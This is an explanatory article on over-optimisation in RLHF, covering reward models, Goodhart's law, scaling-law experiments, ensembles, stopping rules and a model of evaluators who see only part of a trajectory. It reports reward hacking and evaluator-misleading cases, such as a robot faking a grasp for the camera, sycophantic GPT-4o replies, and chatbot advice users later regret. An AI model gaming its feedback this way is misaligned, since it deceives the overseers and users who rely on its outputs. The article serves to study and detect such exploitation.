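# Over-optimisation of human feedback, and the optimal policy as a baseline for detecting it

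## How human feedback trains a policy, and how the policy can exploit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, people can fairly easily pick the better of two summaries, even though it is hard to define a good summary. Researchers first made the method work at scale on simulated robots and video games. It then became a standard way of turning a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers have since added other training signals, including data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) still describes human feedback as central to this stage of training.

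Training on human feedback rewards the system for what people approve of, which can differ from what they want. A system trained hard enough to win approval may therefore win it in ways that do them no good. This is hard to detect because anyone checking would look first at the approval score, which would still be high.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A trained language model is one, since it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations it passes through, which for a chatbot may be no more than a prompt and an answer. Suppose that the person whose goals matter would give each situation s a reward R(s). The return G of a trajectory is then the sum of those rewards, with later ones discounted if the person cares less about them:

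G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The true value J of a policy is its expected return, which is the average of G over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Training should raise J. But R exists at most in the person's head, and may not exist even there as a precise function, so nobody can compute J directly.

RLHF replaces it with something computable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) first let the current policy act and cut its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds. A human evaluator watched two clips and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.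 The procedure is the same for a language model, except that the evaluator reads alternative answers to one prompt.

To learn anything from these choices, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, or the Bradley–Terry model. In the version of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the probability that the evaluator prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

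P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in returns into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently the evaluator follows that difference. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses each of two trajectories with equal returns half the time. If one trajectory's return is higher by 2, the evaluator chooses it about 88% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, over 99% of the time. With β = 0.1, a difference of 2 lowers the figure to only 55%. Christiano and colleagues expected human raters to make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. Under that assumption, the rater chooses the better trajectory at most 95% of the time.

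If people did choose this way and saw everything that happened, RLHF with unlimited comparisons could identify the best policy. Each choice probability determines the difference between two returns, so the comparisons would give every trajectory's return up to a constant (Lang and colleagues credit this result to Skalse and colleagues). Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change how policies rank. The policy can exploit the feedback when people choose differently or don't see everything that happened.

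The next step is the reward model, a neural network that developers train on the comparisons to predict which output the evaluator would prefer. They need it because reinforcement learning takes far more trials than anyone could watch: the 2017 experiments used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The network gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

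−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got more comparisons from each reading by asking their contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

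Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. The policy starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human-written examples, and developers usually charge it for moving away from that starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained on the reward

r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

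where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the price. (They write β for the price. It has nothing to do with the β of the choice model.) Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. Take a prompt to which the starting model gives either of two answers with equal probability. A policy that does the same has a KL divergence of 0, one that splits 90 to 10 has about 0.37, and one that always gives the same answer has about 0.69. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model would produce once in a million tries has about 13.8.

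Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the change improves the outputs. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), it had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

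RLHF still works well, and the proxy is a good one, at least early in training. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of their smaller feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

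### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Among the outputs that the starting model in RLHF tends to produce, people mostly prefer those with higher reward-model scores. This is the regularity, and optimising the policy for higher scores puts pressure on it.

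*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that can make the regularity break down, taken from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, fit RLHF closely. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who play badly. In the extremal case, optimisation moves outside the range where the correlation held, and behaviour there can be very different, with little warning. The KL penalty is mostly a defence against the extremal case.

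In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Long tails favour the strong version. For a reward model, this suggests that average accuracy is the wrong thing to focus on. A few enormous overestimates may matter more than many small errors, because a strong optimiser will end up at those overestimates.

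Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true value stops rising and begins to fall. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has improved on the proxy for new prompts as well as old ones, so scoring its responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem.

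### Three gaps between the score and the goal

The score that training raises can diverge from the person's real goals because of the reward model, the evaluator or the passage of time. Any of the three can let a policy gain score without gaining true value, and we distinguish them because they need different fixes.

A reward model can mispredict the evaluator. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to its training on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people's edits both improved and shortened a summary, other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit that difference by writing longer summaries than people want.

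Raw accuracy is a poor guide to the size of this gap. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their contractors' preferences correctly about 72% of the time, but the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the shortfall is ordinary human disagreement. The remaining errors matter if the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the reward model misjudges.

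When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons for the game of Pong at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a companion post, explains that the agent kept exploring situations on which the reward predictor had no feedback, and that the predictor's estimates for some of them were too high. An evaluator shown those volleys would presumably have marked them down, so the problem has a fairly simple, if expensive, fix, which is to keep collecting feedback on the policy's current behaviour.

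Collecting new comparisons does not help when the evaluator misjudges the behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) is the primary account of the classic example, which comes from the same 2017 collaboration. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, but the evaluators watched through a camera, and its flat image made depth hard to judge. The robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

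Even a reward model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would have given those clips a high score, because the evaluators did like them. A thousand more comparisons through the same camera would have confirmed the error. The behaviour could arise without the robot intending to deceive anyone, because some movements looked like grasping and training reinforced whatever looked like grasping. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

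Language models offer more room for this than a robot arm does. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can consult web pages its users never see, yet those users still rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Even evaluators who see everything can misjudge. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier project whose labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. They trained their own labelers closely, and these labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. That worked because the researchers could judge a summary by reading it alongside the post. If even the experts can't judge an output, they can't train labelers to do so. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the labelers also had to guess what other people meant by the prompts they had written.

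The remaining gap arises over time, when the evaluator approves of something they later regret. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with 200 online participants who shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot when they finished shopping and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Half used a model trained on immediate approval, and half used a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

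| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on approval after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models receive nearly the same immediate ratings. But buying nothing counts as a utility of 0, so the first model's customers would on average have done better to leave without buying anything. Both models learned from feedback that another language model simulated, so the experiment shows that real people give good ratings to advice they later regret, but not that training on real people's ratings produces such advice. The study also involves two of the gaps. An evaluator with the product table could have caught the false claims immediately.

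Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers also found a cluster of about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many of these users regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). No evidence links the regretted messages to the thumbs-up ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a stable wish to defer. Waiting for regret would also miss cases, because most of the users who acted on a false belief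 that Claude had encouraged went on believing it.

Any of the three gaps can lead to the same behaviour. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic; Lambert cites a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and received warm encouragement. The cause could be a reward model that overvalues agreement, evaluators who can't check a claim and reward the confident reply, or users who enjoy the flattery today but not next month. The score is high in every case, and the transcript alone doesn't show which cause was responsible.

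A developer who suspects exploitation has to look at something other than the score. Counting the evaluator's mistakes isn't enough by itself, because people also misjudge good policies, overrating some outcomes and missing the merit of others. A mistake about one policy doesn't prove that training exploited that mistake. Better evidence would be that people's mistakes favour the trained policy more than they favour some other policy. The developer then has to choose the other policy, which could be the model before training, an earlier checkpoint, a careful human doing the same task or, as Lang and colleagues chose, the policy that would best serve the person's real goals.

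## Measuring when further optimisation starts to do harm

A developer who knew where over-optimisation begins could stop optimising there. Finding that point requires estimating the true value at many stages of optimisation, and each estimate would need many human judgements. The main experiments have therefore used another model in place of human judges.

### A gold reward model in place of people

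In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on their contractors' rankings, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and optimised GPT-3 models using only the proxies' scores. They computed the gold scores separately, to track what the proxies were meant to predict.

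They optimised in two ways. One was the reinforcement learning of ordinary RLHF. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy. It also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy's, by a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n.

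With natural logarithms, this comes to about 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000 answers, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

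### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. The formulas that fitted best were

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, α determines the gain from optimisation, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Both α and β vary between the two methods and between proxies. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that worked, rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

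The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β exp(α/β − 1).

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. These are illustrative values, not fitted ones.

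| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain in the gold score comes from the first ten samples, and the score falls only a little even far past the peak. It would not return to 0 until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n needs too much compute to reach the worst of over-optimisation.

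Reinforcement learning has no such protection. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. It then falls to 0.79 at a divergence of 100 and returns to its starting value near 150, while the proxy score rises throughout.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so these figures don't mean that best-of-n optimises less at a given KL divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Some of the change in the policy that KL divergence measures may be unrelated to the reward. A KL limit that suits one method therefore can't be carried over to another.

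### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n example, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the score there. The peak is more sensitive to β in the reinforcement-learning formula, because β appears in an exponent. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

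"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger policy did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak reassurance, because the paper compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. It also warns that the curves might not hold once policies can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

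The KL penalty did not move the gold score's peak. Penalised runs reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but their gold score followed the same curve and stopped earlier along it. A penalty of the right size would make a run settle near the peak, but the developer would need the gold curve to choose it. By contrast, Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Training settings may explain the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues thought their result could be particularly sensitive to them.

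Fresh labels ought to do better. Suppose the developer splits a run of total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model on the current policy's outputs before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of relabelling. In the example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.0. But Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from the fitted curve and did not run the experiment, and the formula can't keep holding as the rounds become more numerous and shorter.

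### Why the gold score falls, and what a KL penalty can guarantee

It isn't obvious that an imperfect proxy should lead to a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold score is then

proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score, so increasing the proxy score still improves the gold score. The gold score can fall only if the errors are of a different kind, such as errors that have longer tails or depend on how good the answer is.

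In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied how heavy-tailed rewards affect a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They proved that if the proxy rewards of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy meets both. If the true value is light-tailed, so that the extreme rewards come from error, a policy can meet both without being any better than the starting policy.

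Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy follows it 99% of the time and produces an output with a reward above 1,000 the rest of the time. This raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the new policy instead produces a reward above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs, the average still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), the first of these policies would have a KL divergence of nearly 10. The KL penalty strongly discourages extreme outputs only if the starting policy almost never produces them.

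The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without bound.

To see which case applies to real reward models, researchers examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence (nats are the units used with natural logarithms) and raised the average reward by about 0.02. They searched only a minute fraction of the possible sequences, so they can't rule out something worse.

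If light tails are the normal case, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between error and true value. In their example, the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but is noisy on mediocre ones. An extremely high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore stops improving the outputs, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

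A developer could rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if its reward were confined to a fixed range.

### Ensembles of reward models

If optimisation does harm because a reward model overrates particular outputs, a second reward model might not overrate the same ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models at a time. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

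Suppose five proxies give one answer the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because of the single score of 7. The second answer ranks higher if we use the lowest score instead, by 2.5 to 2. It also ranks higher under the variance penalty. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer's score falls to 1, while the second's stays at 2.5.

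The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither taking the ensemble's lowest score nor penalising variance led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large and lost a good deal of performance.

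These are good results for a method that takes fairly little compute, but an ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. The five proxies had the same pretrained network and the same labels, and differed in the random starting point of the final layer and the order of the data. If all five had learned that longer answers are better, even their lowest score for a long answer would be too high.

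### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a developer could stop optimising in time without seeing the true reward. They described each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. This list of frequencies, η, is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the attainable points form a solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space, and the return rises at a constant rate as the policy moves that way. The difference between the proxy and true rewards can then be expressed as the angle between their directions.

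A two-dimensional example shows why the true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose you are walking across a field, where the proxy rewards progress due east and the true reward rises fastest 60° north of east. Each metre east increases both rewards, adding 1 unit of proxy and 0.5 of true reward. Then you reach a wall running from north-west to south-east, which represents the limit of what policies can do. You can only get further east by following it south-east, where each metre gains 0.71 units of proxy and loses 0.26 of true reward.

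Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. The developer supplies θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward, and stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. On the right, ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that contributes equally to every policy. In the field this length is 1. Sin 60° is 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.71. If the developer knew that the angle was at most 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and the walker would correctly continue, because the true reward would still be rising.

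They tried the rule on grid worlds and other small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule allows for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop even when further optimisation would have increased the actual one. In the field example, the true reward might have pointed south of east, and following the wall would then have been right.

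The rule would be hard to apply to a language model because estimating how often the model takes every action in every situation takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. Choosing θ is a deeper difficulty, since the guarantee fails if θ is too small. A developer might choose it by checking the reward model against people's judgements of ordinary answers, but that θ would be too small if the reward model's worst errors were on answers that the starting policy rarely produces. The stopping point may be more useful as a signal to collect more feedback, an idea that Karwowski and colleagues raise but mostly leave to future work.

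### Measurements and remedies since 2025

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of the amount of comparison data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached as n increased. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The result held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

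They had predicted this from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. In that model, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows in proportion to √K, which is the d of the earlier curves. Once K exceeds the other term, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slowly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would increase it by less than 3%.

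The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fitted the smallest proxy about as well. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, so the budget rule still needs testing on a policy that changes during training.

Recent remedies still mostly restrict how far the policy moves or try to improve the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats the KL penalty as effective but restrictive, because it also keeps the policy away from good answers. It offers a diagnostic for stopping a run when the policy begins to exploit the reward model. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The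 researchers compared the policy's internal activations on eight exploitative outputs and eight normal ones and found clear differences. This suggests that activations could help detect exploitation, but sixteen outputs are too few to show how reliably. Their remedy lets the reward model adapt to the policy's activations as the policy changes.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting optimisation and improving the reward. Less optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and a better reward can still fail if it is optimised hard enough. The recommendation seems right, and it fits the older results of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles needed a small KL penalty to work fully in reinforcement learning.

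### Errors that the gold model shares

A developer without a gold model can use a second reward model in its place. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. A developer can use this method to detect when a policy has begun to exploit the quirks of one reward model, but not to detect the evaluators' errors, because both halves came from the same evaluators.

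The gold-model experiments have the same limitation. For the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". Most people would prefer "A sponge", but the pothole answer counts as an improvement because the experiment defines a good answer by its gold score.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. If a gold model were trained on the judgements of the robot's evaluators, the gold score would rise along with the proxy score as the robot got better at faking the grasp, and the curve would show no peak. An ensemble trained on the same judgements would also score the faked grasps highly.

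The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to test the final system on fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts rather than trust the reward-model score. Such a test would have shown what the robot was doing only if the new evaluators had a second camera.

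## Separating how good the result looks from how good it is

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, Lang and colleagues presented a model that, unlike the gold-model experiments, allows for an evaluator who is wrong. It separates how good a policy is from how good it looks to someone who sees only part of what it did. Two kinds of error cause the difference, and training can change either one.

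### What the evaluator sees and believes

In this model, the policy observes the full state of its environment at every step, while the evaluator's observations may omit much of it (partial observability). O(τ) denotes everything the evaluator sees of a trajectory τ, and it may be the same for two different trajectories.

The evaluator fills the gap with a belief. After seeing o, they give each trajectory τ′ a probability b(τ′ | o) of being what really happened. They still care about what happened, so they value what they saw at the expected return under that belief:

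V(o) = Σ b(τ′ | o) G(τ′), summing over all trajectories τ′.

They then compare what they saw of two trajectories using the choice rule from ordinary RLHF, with V in place of the true return:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))).

The apparent return of a trajectory, G_obs(τ), is V(O(τ)), the value the evaluator gives to what they see of it. The apparent value of a policy, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the trajectories the policy might produce, just as the true value J is the average of G.

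Invented numbers for the robot that only appeared to grasp an object show how apparent and true return can differ. A real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. On camera, a real grasp looks the same as a hand held in front of the object, and an evaluator who sees this image thinks a real grasp is 70% likely. They value the image at 0.7 × 10 = 7, so both trajectories have an apparent return of 7, although their true returns are 10 and 0. If the hand visibly misses, the evaluator is certain that there was no grasp and gives the trajectory its true return of 0.

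Lang and colleagues allow the evaluator's belief to be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, however unreasonable, so the model covers both gullible and suspicious evaluators.

### Why RLHF selects the policy that looks best

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator's choices are based on true returns. With β = 0.2, the evaluator chooses the apparent grasp over the visible miss with probability σ(0.2 × 7), which is about 80%. Given enough comparisons, the learner can estimate this probability and work backwards to the difference in return. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is about 1.4, and dividing by β gives about 7. The learner infers the same difference for the real grasp and the fake one, because the evaluator treats them identically.

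Here, unlimited comparisons determine every trajectory's apparent return, G_obs, up to a constant, as they do the true return under full observation. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest J_obs, which is the average G_obs.

This argument needs unlimited comparisons, so it leaves out the reward model's own prediction errors.

It also needs deterministic observations, which means that a given trajectory always looks the same. Suppose instead that a trajectory looks worth 10 to the evaluator half the time and 0 the other half, so its apparent return is 5. The evaluator compares it with a trajectory that always looks worth 0. With β = 1, they prefer the first trajectory nearly every time when it looks worth 10 and half the time when it looks worth 0, or about 75% of the time overall. Inferring the difference in return from that 75% gives only 1.1 instead of 5.

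Finally, the learner must be able to assign any return to any trajectory. Apparent returns aren't always sums of rewards for individual states, so a reward model that adds up such rewards may be unable to represent them. The assumption fits chatbots better, because their reward models usually give one score to a whole answer.

Training without a reward model wouldn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and Lang and colleagues argue that it still maximises the same apparent returns.

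### Overestimation and underestimation

For a single trajectory, the two errors are

- overestimation error: E+(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))
- underestimation error: E−(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

A trajectory can have an overestimation error or an underestimation error above zero, but not both. The fake grasp has an overestimation error of 7, and the real grasp has an underestimation error of 3. A policy's E+ is the average overestimation error over the trajectories it might produce, and its E− is the average underestimation error over the same trajectories.

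The link to apparent value takes two steps. If the evaluator overestimates a trajectory, then E+(τ) is G_obs(τ) − G(τ) and E−(τ) is zero. If they underestimate it, E+(τ) is zero and −E−(τ) is again G_obs(τ) − G(τ). So for every trajectory,

G_obs(τ) − G(τ) = E+(τ) − E−(τ).

Averaging both sides over the policy's trajectories and rearranging gives

J_obs = J + E+ − E−.

In a simple case, each answer is either right or wrong, and an evaluator either accepts or rejects it. If 60 of 100 answers are right, and the evaluator accepts 15 wrong ones and rejects 5 right ones, they accept 60 + 15 − 5 = 70 answers.

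The table applies the identity to three policies for the robot. The first tries to grasp the object, succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly misses. The second always holds its hand in front of the object. The third acts like the first, then turns after a successful grasp to show the object from the side. This removes all doubt, but the delay reduces the return from 10 to 8.

| Policy | True value, J | E+ | E− | Apparent value, J_obs |
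|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 6.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Holds hand in front | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Tries to grasp, then shows the object | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

RLHF would select the second policy, which never grasps anything. The first policy has the highest true value but the lowest apparent value. Adding a point of overestimation or removing a point of underestimation raises the score as much as a point of real improvement.

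Mistakes that make no difference to the return don't count towards the errors. If using either hand is worth the same, an evaluator who thinks the robot used its left hand when it used its right adds nothing to the errors. This limits the errors to mistakes about things the person cares about, but nobody can calculate them from the feedback alone, because both errors depend on the true return G.

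### Four ways to change the errors

A policy can raise or lower either error relative to another policy. Lang and colleagues describe raising an error as misleading the evaluator, because the evaluator's estimates become less accurate, and lowering one as informing the evaluator. The table also shows how each change affects the apparent value if the true value and the other error stay the same.

| | Policy raises the error | Policy lowers the error |
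|---|---|---|
| Overestimation, E+ | Misleads, and looks better | Informs, and looks worse |
| Underestimation, E− | Misleads, and looks worse | Informs, and looks better |

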